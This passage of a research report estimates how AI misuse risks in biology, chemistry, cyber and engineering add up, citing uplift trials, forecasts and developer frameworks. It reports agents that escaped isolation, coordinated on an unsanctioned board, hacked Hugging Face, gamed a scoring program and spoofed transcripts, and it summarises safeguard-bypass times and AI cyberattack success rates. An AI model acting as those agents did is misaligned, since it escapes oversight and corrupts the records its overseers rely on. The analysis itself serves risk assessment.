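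Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges directly to AI models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs on a computer, with simple instructions that contained no real cyber expertise. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than 20 dollars. A person only had to step in occasionally, when a process got stuck. Within months, the null result from the human trial was a poor guide to what a novice could achieve, because the novice no longer had to do the work.

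Knowledge and practical skill are separate obstacles in biology, chemistry and engineering. In biology, for example, an attacker with a better model still needs someone who can do the lab work, or a laboratory that will do it for them. In cyber, a model that has the knowledge can also supply the skill. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that expert human labour is the scarce resource in large operations, and that AI expands what attackers can do mainly by relieving that shortage. He also mentions that the effects of an attack are hard to predict, a delivery problem that more expert labour may not solve.

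RAND's challenges used undefended systems with known weaknesses, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need active defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found, according to TechInformed, that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. RAND's result weakens that conclusion for short attacks on undefended systems, but doesn't settle the question for long ones. Models have also improved since. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, without its usual safeguards, GPT-6 Astra turned known software flaws into working attacks in 42.4 per cent of cases on one test, compared with 30.3 per cent for its predecessor.

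Even in cyber, the assistant doesn't relieve every bottleneck. A criminal still has to collect the ransom and avoid arrest, and a group that wants to shut down a power grid needs to know what its intrusion will do. Some of these obstacles also exist in the other domains, so a cyberattacker who gets past the technical bottleneck still faces the shared ones.

### Bombs, drones and nuclear devices

Developers have published very little about engineering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems as the three areas that the Forum's members broadly agree on. These include radiological and nuclear weapons but not drones or ordinary explosives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that people sometimes add explosives to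 the CBRN group. The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 card has one entry for radiological and nuclear risks and one for chemical risks.

The obstacles differ so much within engineering that one estimate for the whole domain would be misleading. People have long built crude bombs without AI, so knowledge was probably never the main obstacle, and an assistant may provide little uplift. It may also provide little uplift for a nuclear weapon, because advice cannot supply the fissile material.

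Drones and attacks on infrastructure fall in between, because much of the work is software. The developers of the drone swarm in Anthropic's weapons cases already had the hardware. If an AI model can write control software as readily as it can break into a computer, the remaining obstacles for drones would be getting the hardware and escaping notice. Nobody has published a trial like RAND's or Hong and colleagues' that measures how much help a novice gets in this domain. Estimates of the uplift here, and any total that includes them, are therefore mostly guesses.

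### Do capabilities rise together?

Even if the domains present different obstacles, one improvement in a model could make it more helpful in all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model that does well at maths therefore usually does well at coding.

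Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. One component explained about half of the variation, and all the benchmarks with large weights in it had weights of the same sign. They included tests of graduate-level science (weight 0.30), computer-aided design (0.24) and fixing software faults (0.23). These tests measure harmless skills related to those an attacker would want in chemistry or biology, engineering and cyber, but none measures dangerous ability directly.

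Researchers disagree about whether a single ability underlies AI models' scores on different tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied a method from human intelligence testing to 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and found that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an earlier analysis that found one general factor with another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, which inflates the correlations. That weakens the case for one underlying ability. But attackers will use whatever the newest assistant can do, and newer assistants have tended to be better at nearly everything.

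Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why a model's scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at computer tasks with many steps but less good at advanced maths. In a deep world, a biology-only model is nearly impossible to build, and a developer who wants a better research assistant has to accept some extra ability in every dangerous domain. In a contingent world, a developer could in principle leave some abilities out. UK AISI mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful data before training can do this, though it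 is unclear how well the technique works in practice.

Capabilities that rise together make catastrophes in different domains more likely to happen in the same year, but they don't by themselves make the total risk differ from the sum. Suppose the four domains have entirely separate attackers, and there is a one in ten chance that the next model relieves an obstacle common to all of them. If it does, each domain has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe a year; otherwise each has a 0.1 per cent chance. Averaged over both cases, each domain's risk is 1.09 per cent, and the four sum to 4.36 per cent. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the case where the model relieves the obstacle. The chance of two or more catastrophes in the same year is 0.5 per cent, about seven times what it would be if the four risks were independent. So evidence that a model had relieved a shared obstacle in one domain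 should raise estimates for the others too.

Safeguards do not reliably improve as models become more capable. In a test by UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attempts to bypass their refusals. Developers have put most effort into blocking biological misuse. UK AISI's experts needed ten minutes to bypass one system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to bypass those of another system released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to bypass, partly because some monitoring systems cover only one kind. An assistant may therefore have as much knowledge of explosives or network intrusion as of viruses, yet be much easier to misuse for the first two.

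## Can several domains together add more than the sum?

If attackers are flexible, a general assistant adds less risk than the sum. The simple proof that it can never add more than the sum relied on four conditions: help in one domain does nothing for an attack in another, defences are the same whichever models exist, nobody makes more than one attempt, and the pool of attackers is the same whichever models developers release. A general assistant could violate all four.

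In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales makes the broadest case that AI harms are worse together. His central claim, which he calls INTERACTION, is that several harms operating together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. His paper covers unemployment, inequality and accidents as well as misuse, and the catastrophes he considers would destroy humanity's long-term potential, a far higher threshold than SB 53's fifty casualties. He claims only that such a polycrisis is plausible enough to be worth exploring, not that it is likely.

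### Plans that need several kinds of skill

When the steps of a plan need skills from different domains, an assistant that helps with all of them can add several times the risk that single-domain models would add separately, as in the earlier two-step example. Bales and 80,000 Hours both suggest that cyberattacks could spread the knowledge needed to build weapons. Two domains can also combine in a single attack, for example if a cyber intrusion delayed the emergency services on the day of a bombing. Help with the bombing would raise its chance of success, help with the intrusion would raise the number of deaths, and the two effects would still multiply.

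Money can also link domains. A group that learns to steal through computer networks can spend the proceeds on a laboratory. A biological attack would require both money and biological knowledge, and a model limited to cyber or to biology would help the group get only one of them, so neither separate estimate would include that attack.

Two skills add more than the sum when a plan needs both, but less when either would do. Anterola and colleagues, for example, allow for several alternative routes at the acquisition and delivery stages of a biological attack, and the attacker needs only one at each stage. If three routes each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success and he could try them all, he would get through that stage 27 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 30 per cent that adding the chances would give.

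A general assistant could also spare an attacker from recruiting specialists, any of whom might inform on him. In an invented example, a plan needs four specialists from different fields, and each has a one in five chance of giving it away. With all four, the plan stays secret 41 per cent of the time. A single-domain model that replaces one of them raises that to 51 per cent, so the gains from four such models, each measured alone, sum to about 41 percentage points. A general assistant that replaces all four removes the risk, a gain of 59 points, which is 44 per cent larger than the sum. If each specialist had only a one in twenty chance of talking, the general assistant's gain would be 8 per cent larger than the sum. The effect is largest for people who can't trust their associates, which probably includes most would-be mass murderers.

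The main reply is that advice does not remove physical obstacles. If an assistant made every stage of a plan certain except one with a 1 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would have a 1 per cent chance. The combined risk could then be many times the sum of the risks from each domain and still be small.

Attackers may also avoid complicated plans when a simple one will do, as those who adapted to Israel's West Bank Barrier did. Among the misuse cases Anthropic has published, only the Russian espionage operation comes close to combining domains. The laboratory and cyber trials described earlier each stayed within one domain, so they couldn't have detected extra gain from combining skills. The multiplication is sound, but the belief that attackers would choose plans where it matters rests on reasoning.

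### Strain on defenders

Bales argues for INTERACTION mainly by describing how some harms could leave society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state, rich people could insulate themselves from the damage and so do little about it, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is wrong. These mechanisms have little to do with biological, chemical, cyber or engineering attacks. Only what he calls the exhaustion of societal capacity applies to them directly. A government that is treating the victims of one attack, investigating it and guarding against the next has fewer people and less money for anything else.

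His main example is Covid in Britain, which consumed government, medical and scientific resources and at its peaks left the health system with little spare capacity. He adds that a series of disasters can cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions use their remaining resources poorly. One attack can also directly damage the defences against another, as when a cyberattack disables infrastructure that emergency services need.

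Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 1,000 serious casualties at once, and a chemical attack and a bombing would each injure 800 people. Ten per cent of treated patients die, as do 50 per cent of untreated ones. If the attacks happen months apart, each kills 80 people, for a total of 160. If they happen in the same week, 600 people go untreated and 400 die, two and a half times as many.

Independent attacks would rarely coincide like that. If each kind happened once a decade on average, one of each would fall within a week of the other about once in 2,600 years, and the extra deaths would raise the long-run toll by only 0.6 per cent. If the hospitals instead needed a year to recover, and a second attack during that year did as much extra damage as one in the same week, overlaps would occur about once in 50 years and the toll would rise by 30 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest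 for epidemics and for infrastructure that takes years to repair. Attackers could also time two attacks to coincide, but only if they had the resources for both.

Strain also depends more on the number of attacks than on the number of domains. If a fixed group of flexible attackers makes ten attempts a year whichever models exist, defenders face no more attacks with a general assistant than with a biology-only model. Spreading the attempts over four domains might ease the strain, because the people who repair computer networks are not the ones who treat an epidemic. But it makes preparation more expensive, which is why the total exceeded the sum in the earlier example based on Brown and Cox's figures.

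Interactions can reduce harm too. Bales acknowledges in his notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that also limits other harms, and that AI might strengthen governments. He sets these possibilities aside because he is interested in the worst scenarios. That is reasonable for his purpose, but his argument therefore can't establish whether interactions make things worse on balance.

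Anterola and colleagues make a similar simplification when they assume that AI gives defenders no help. They then test this assumption on the most common cybercrime, such as phishing and business email fraud. If defensive AI cancelled half of the extra harm from these crimes, their estimate of the cyber harm that Claude Mythos Preview would add would fall from $68 billion a year to $43 billion. If it cancelled three-quarters, the estimate would fall to $31 billion. A general assistant also gives a hospital, a police force or a network administrator expertise in several domains, which could relieve some of the strain. Covid is good evidence that one very large disaster can exhaust a country's spare capacity, but there is no comparable evidence that misuse in one domain would make misuse in another much worse.

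### One person, several projects

The argument that total risk stays low because the domains share a pool of attackers assumes that each attacker can manage only one project. But Bostrom notes that two well-funded groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, each sought both nuclear and biological weapons. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, might let a single person manage more than one project too.

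In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra attacks due to AI as a fraction of today's number. They list this as a limitation, because once AI systems operate autonomously at machine speed, the volume of attacks may depend on what the systems can do rather than on how many attackers there are. They don't measure this effect, but they report how quickly the underlying ability has developed. No model released before 2026 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten tries and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

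An incident in July 2026 is evidence that the number of people behind an attack need not limit its size. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR investigated on site at OpenAI for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and that they then worked together for days on ways to get the scoring program to accept their cheating. This was not misuse, since no person had asked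 for or directed the attack, and the agents seem to have been trying to find out how the scoring worked.

In the earlier example of ten people, the four separate gains summed to 0.8 successes a year, while the general assistant added 0.2. Now suppose that agents make the AI-assisted attempts, which succeed 3 per cent of the time, on top of whatever people do themselves. A biology-only agent working for each of the ten people adds ten attempts, or 0.3 successes. The other three single-domain agents also add 0.3 each, so the sum is 1.2. A general agent makes forty extra attempts and also adds 1.2. This is six times the general assistant's earlier gain, and it equals the sum but doesn't exceed it.

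Agents therefore remove a reason for estimating the total risk below the sum, but they don't justify an estimate above it. That would require work on one project to help another, for instance if an agent raised money or found a way to avoid attention that served all four.

Agents can bring the total risk only part of the way back to the sum of the separate risks. They can do all the work only in cyber. In the other domains someone still has to handle materials, and that person's time is as limited as before. Running several projects also gives the authorities more chances to notice. If each project has a one in five chance of being discovered, and discovering one ends them all, a person running four can expect only about twice as many successes as a person running one.

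Computing power costs money, so an attacker who relies on agents might be limited by his budget instead of his time. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the simulated network by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. If results follow that curve, someone who splits 100 million tokens evenly among four projects keeps nearly 80 per cent of the performance on each, and so gets about three times as much in total as from one project. A shortage of time would therefore hold back an attacker who does the work himself much more than a tight budget would hold back one who relies on agents.

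A developer that sees one customer running several suspicious projects could cut that customer off, which would make its monitoring a shared bottleneck of the kind described earlier. But 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined in its investigation were spoofed, so a developer may need records that the agents can't alter. The evidence that agents can multiply one person's attempts is already strong for cyber, but for the physical domains the argument is still a forecast about robots, commercial laboratories or hired help.

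### More people who might try

The sum includes only what single-domain models can do, but a general assistant also has abilities that belong to none of the four domains, such as persuasion. If it can persuade people to attack, it increases the number of potential attackers in every domain. No test of a chemistry-only model would include this effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The AI models shifted opinions by roughly 13 to 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic. Randomly recruited members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3.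 In the remaining experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Most of the AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A violent group could use an AI that can write this much to look for recruits, including the specialists the group lacks. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario in which persuasive AI makes it easy to recruit technically skilled people for mass-casualty attacks,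 but its likelihood ratings for such scenarios are based on initial intuition.

Changing someone's view of a policy is a long way from getting him to kill. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and giving away part of a bonus costs very little. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment the researchers could detect no effect on new donations. A plot that takes months would need a recruiter who keeps talking, though an AI model can do that cheaply, and Hackenburg and colleagues think its influence may depend on how often people converse with it. We can also infer little from average shifts about the one person in a million who might act. Persuasion can also shrink the pool of people who might act, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that chatbots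 can talk people out of conspiracy beliefs.

Growth in the pool of attackers pushes the total well above the sum when they are specialists, but mostly offsets the discount when they are flexible. In the example of ten flexible people making one attempt each, the sum is 0.8 successes a year. The assistant would add 0.5 if its persuasion doubled their number, and would add 0.8 only if it tripled their number. With forty people, ten tied to each domain, the sum is also 0.8, but doubling the pool would raise the assistant's contribution to 2.0.

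Imitation could enlarge the pool of potential attackers even if nobody tries to persuade anyone. Bostrom expects some small fraction of people to choose any act, however reckless or immoral, especially when it is "a culturally salient affordance", an option everybody has heard of. His example is a city-destroying weapon after its first use.

How far imitation raises the total above the sum depends on what the imitators copy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every successful attack inspires five more attempts, and that an attempt succeeds one time in ten with AI help and never without it. If imitators copy the method, a biology-only model leads to as many biological attacks as a general assistant does, and the sum already includes them. If they copy only the idea of mass killing and choose their own methods, so that the five attempts spread evenly over the four domains, a biology-only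 model helps with just a quarter of the attempts. Each original success then leads to 1.14 successes in all, including the original and every later round of imitation. With a general assistant it leads to 2, which makes the total 1.75 times the sum.

The evidence on imitation covers only cases where people copy the same method. Hijackings rose after successful hijackings, but that doesn't show that news of a chemical attack would prompt someone to attempt a biological one.

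The remaining possibility is that people who had thought they couldn't cause mass harm would decide that they could. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and that AI could give the ability to people who have only the motive. His example, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*, is a "disturbed loner" who gains the abilities of a virologist with a doctorate. He also acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but thinks that unskilled and disturbed people might gain the most from AI. These two claims are compatible, because if attacks are difficult, the people who get far enough to appear in the records will be the able ones, even if most people who want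 to attack lack the ability.

Righetti's estimates imply that, without AI, the 200 million people in his least qualified group would make about two attempts a year to start an epidemic. If AI help made them as likely to try as biologists with doctorates, they would make sixty. Nobody knows whether they are less likely to try because fewer of them want to or because they realize they would probably fail. If it is mostly the second reason, as Amodei's argument implies, better tools would close much of the gap.

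Even a thirtyfold increase wouldn't by itself take the total above the sum. A biology-only model could give Amodei's loner a virologist's skills, so the biology term already includes him. The total exceeds the sum only if a general assistant also tempts people whom no single-domain model would have, such as a man with a grievance and no method in mind who asks the assistant he already uses every day. British gas suicides are some evidence that easy access to a method increases the number of acts. But gas was a single method, and no study has tested whether access to many methods at once would lead more people to act than access to each separately would.

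## Does one domain dominate the total anyway?

How the risks combine matters less if one domain accounts for most of the harm. If four domains are equally risky and attackers always pick the deadliest method open to them, the total could be anywhere from a quarter of the sum of the domains' separate risks to the full sum. If biology made up 95 per cent of that sum, the total would be at most 5 per cent below it, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of biological risk.

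Whether one domain dominates the total depends on how much of the harm comes from rare, very large events, and on whether we count money, incidents or deaths.

### Rare events that outweigh common ones

In an invented example, a hundred bombings a year kill five people each, and a man-made epidemic that kills ten million has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The bombings cause 500 expected deaths a year and the epidemic 10,000, so the epidemic accounts for 95 per cent of the total. But a fifty-year record has a 95 per cent chance of containing no such epidemic. That record would show 25,000 deaths from bombings and none from man-made epidemics, so anyone who ranked the two by it would put bombings first.

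Harm like this is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the average. The strength of this effect depends on how fast attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. Suppose attacks can kill 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to a billion people. If each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack only five times as rare, each step adds twice as many expected deaths as the one below it, and the billion-death attack accounts for half of the total. A second domain with the same frequencies, but where no attack could kill more than 10,000 people, would have about 3 per cent of the expected deaths. If each tenfold rise instead made an attack twenty times as rare, small attacks would cause most of the harm, and the same ceiling would lower the total by only 6 per cent.

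Nobody can measure these frequencies for the largest attacks because there is no historical record of such events, so *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* relies on expert surveys, earlier risk assessments and toy models. Forecasters disagree more as the events get worse. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert gave a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, about four times the median of the superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. For human extinction from engineered pathogens, the experts' median was 1 per cent, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01 per cent.

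The maximum harm in each domain is easier to reason about. Bostrom compares "moderately easy nukes" with "moderately easy bio-doom". In both, five people spend a year on either a small nuclear device or a pathogen, and the only difference is how much harm one success causes. He concludes that the more destructive an incident is, the harder it can be to cause while still threatening civilisation.

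If the device killed 50,000 people and the pathogen a billion, a model that helped with both would have almost the same expected toll as one that helped only with the pathogen, provided the teams chose the pathogen. Bostrom's most disputable assumption is that the two projects are equally difficult. Their expected harm would be equal if the pathogen were 20,000 times harder to make. Biology demands more practical skill than most other methods, but a gap that large would be surprising once a model could teach the skill.

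### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

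*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Their median forecast was again 0.3 per cent, even though an AI model had by then met the condition under which the earlier panel had raised its forecast to 1.5 per cent. The panels were different, and the second may have thought the virology test a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that".

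The same forecasters then learned the results of Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices, in which AI had helped much less than they expected. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when they assumed that a future trial would find 25 per cent of novices succeeding with AI and 5 per cent without it.

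These forecasts cover more than misuse. Parry and colleagues count accidental releases from laboratories as human-caused, and neither question is limited to small groups. The forecasts also give only the chance of passing 100,000 deaths, not the expected toll. Righetti estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people. At that toll, the most sceptical quarter of Parry and colleagues' panel, who gave a chance of 0.005 per cent or less, imply at most 125 expected deaths a year. The most worried quarter, who gave 1 per cent or more, imply at least 25,000. Biology could be a minor part of the total risk or nearly all of it, depending on which quarter is right.

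Righetti also models a main scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. His eleven reviewers' median estimate of expected deaths with AI was lower, at 8,000.

His 90 per cent range for the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is the median of his simulated results, and the average is much higher because the range is so lopsided. For a lognormal curve (one that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale) with the same spread, the average would be about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. Expected harm is an average, so a total should use the higher figure.

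### Half a trillion dollars a year

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that cybercrime now costs about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 billion to a trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions, and built their own from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on security. Their total includes roughly 200 billion dollars in losses to individuals, 200 billion in losses to businesses and 100 billion in spending on defence.

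Most of this harm comes from many small crimes. The highest estimate for WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, is about 10 billion dollars, or 2 per cent of one year's total. AI could therefore do a great deal of harm by making ordinary fraud slightly more common. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20 per cent increase in cybercrime would add 100 billion dollars of harm a year, and a 0.2 per cent increase would add 1 billion. They also doubt that anyone could detect such increases directly, because the data are poor.

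Cyberattacks may be more likely to cause extreme losses than their record suggests. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey of security experts and strong forecasters. When respondents assumed that AI had made elite hacking skills widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their estimates of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

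An attack on a power grid could cost still more. In a scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, reported by Insurance Journal, hackers cut off power to 93 million Americans, costing $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. But GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) estimates that even a $100 billion attack would require a week-long blackout affecting about 100 million people, ten thousand times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

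### Comparing money with deaths

To compare these losses with an epidemic, we need a dollar value for a death. Righetti treats his 12,000 extra deaths a year as equivalent to about 100 billion dollars, or roughly 8 million dollars each. At that rate, present-day cybercrime is as bad as 60,000 deaths a year. Many people would reject this comparison because stolen money still exists and somebody else has it, while a death is a complete loss. But Lukosiute and colleagues leave out deaths from cyberattacks, and there probably are some. In testimony on threats to American infrastructure, Krejsa (2025) cited research suggesting that ransomware attacks on hospitals can meaningfully raise patients' death rates.

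If we accept Righetti's price, we can compare his estimate with the 68 billion dollars of extra cyber harm a year that Anterola and colleagues attribute to a model like Claude Mythos Preview. They tried to apply the same method to both domains but found too little biological evidence to support an estimate. The comparison below therefore uses two separate models that assume different levels of AI ability, so it is rough.

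| Biological estimate | Added biological harm a year | Added cyber harm a year | Biology's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's middle figure | $100 billion | $68 billion | 60% |
| Average of a lognormal curve with the same spread | about $400 billion | $68 billion | 85% |
| Middle figure, with strong safeguards | about $10 billion | $68 billion | 13% |

The last row is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures remove about nine-tenths of the rise above the 0.3 per cent baseline. Biology could therefore account for most of the total risk without these measures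 but very little with them, in which case cyber would dominate.

The cyber column is just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues calculate AI's contribution as a fraction of existing cybercrime. Their estimate of 68 billion would fall to about 14 billion at the bottom of Lukosiute and colleagues' interval and rise to 136 billion at the top.

For adding these two domains, it hardly matters which one is larger, because the attackers behind them are mostly different people.

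### A survey that combines cyberattacks and weapons

A single panel that rated every domain on one scale would be a better guide. The nearest thing to one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts gave anonymous ratings over several rounds and could revise them after reading each other's reasons. The 272 participants rated 24 risks from AI, each person covering those within their expertise. One of these risks covered the use of AI for cyberattacks, for developing or using weapons, and for mass harm. On average, the experts gave it a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, with a 95 per cent interval from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. The average was 12 per cent if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

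That category covers hacking, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the study can't show which domain the experts feared most. The study also defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* presented the result as a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but an expert thinking only of financial losses could have given the same rating. If that expert added up losses over the five years, AI would reach 100 billion dollars by raising cybercrime losses by 4 per cent.

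The epidemic forecasts suggest that much of the 21 per cent comes from something other than epidemics. A 0.3 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths comes to about 1.5 per cent over five years, and the AI-assisted figure of 1.5 per cent a year comes to about 7 per cent. Both are well below 21 per cent, even though the Delphi study's threshold for deaths is ten times higher. Part of the gap may reflect different panels and ways of asking. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, though for far larger death tolls.

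The study's categories also overlap, so it is easy to count a risk twice. Another of the 24, AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities, received 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues say that a case in which AI helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Adding the two would give 42.5 per cent, but no expert gave that figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

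### The largest domain depends on the measure

The table ranks the four domains by three measures of harm. The first two use the record so far, and the third uses the plausible worst case. The entries for chemistry and engineering are judgements because nobody seems to have published comparable forecasts for them.

| Measure | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in an ordinary year | Almost none | Small, with a few deaths | Largest in money | Largest in deaths, mostly from bombs |
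| Single incidents above SB 53's size thresholds | Very rare | Rare | Occasional, mostly through financial damage | Occasional bombings |
| Deaths in the millions | Largest by far | Very unlikely | Only if essential services failed for a long time | Only with nuclear weapons |

In an ordinary year, biological attacks add very little to the total. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Chemical attacks are more common, but START's database records only about 16 deaths a year from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks combined. Bombs kill many more people, though most of that harm would happen without AI.

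The domains are most evenly matched under the legal thresholds. The Tokyo sarin attack would qualify if more than fifty of the injured were seriously hurt. WannaCry would qualify if lost data and interrupted business count as property damage. Anterola and colleagues point out that the figure of 500 billion dollars a year for cybercrime can't be applied directly to SB 53's thresholds, partly because the law covers single incidents. A large bombing would cause more than fifty casualties, but a model that only advised the bomber would probably fall outside the definition, because its weapons clause leaves out conventional explosives.

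Shared attackers matter most on this measure, because no domain is much riskier than the others. If the yearly chance of an incident above the threshold is 2 per cent for cyber and 1 per cent for each of the other three domains, and the same flexible group is behind those three, the figures add up to 5 per cent but the chance of at least one incident is about 3 per cent. For incidents that kill millions, the same overlap would barely change the total, because a chemical release does not spread from person to person and a drone reaches only the people near it. A nuclear weapon could kill that many, but Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed to have ever had one.

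### Attackers who don't choose the deadliest domain

Even if biology accounts for nearly all of the expected deaths, the total for a general assistant can be far below the sum of the separate risks, because some attackers may prefer a less deadly method that seems more likely to work. Suppose a biology-only model would lead to 12,000 expected deaths a year, and an engineering-only model would lead the same people to cause 500. If a general assistant offers both and half of them choose drones instead of biological weapons, the total is 6,250. That is half of the sum, although engineering makes up only 4 per cent of it.

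Skills from other domains can also increase the risk in the dominant one. Righetti's higher estimate assumes that AI helps with planning an attack and evading the authorities as well as with laboratory work. A model limited to biology might offer only the laboratory help, in which case an estimate based on testing it would be too low. If the other help raised the biological toll by a tenth, it would add 1,200 deaths a year, more than twice the whole engineering risk in the example.

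## How do developers and governments total the risk, and what do errors cost?

The companies that build the leading AI models judge misuse one danger at a time. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and many have since published safety frameworks that include such thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of three of these frameworks in July 2026, and the wording they compared does not limit a model's total misuse risk.

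| Framework | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Two thresholds: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe, and help with weapons far more damaging than Covid-19 | No threshold |
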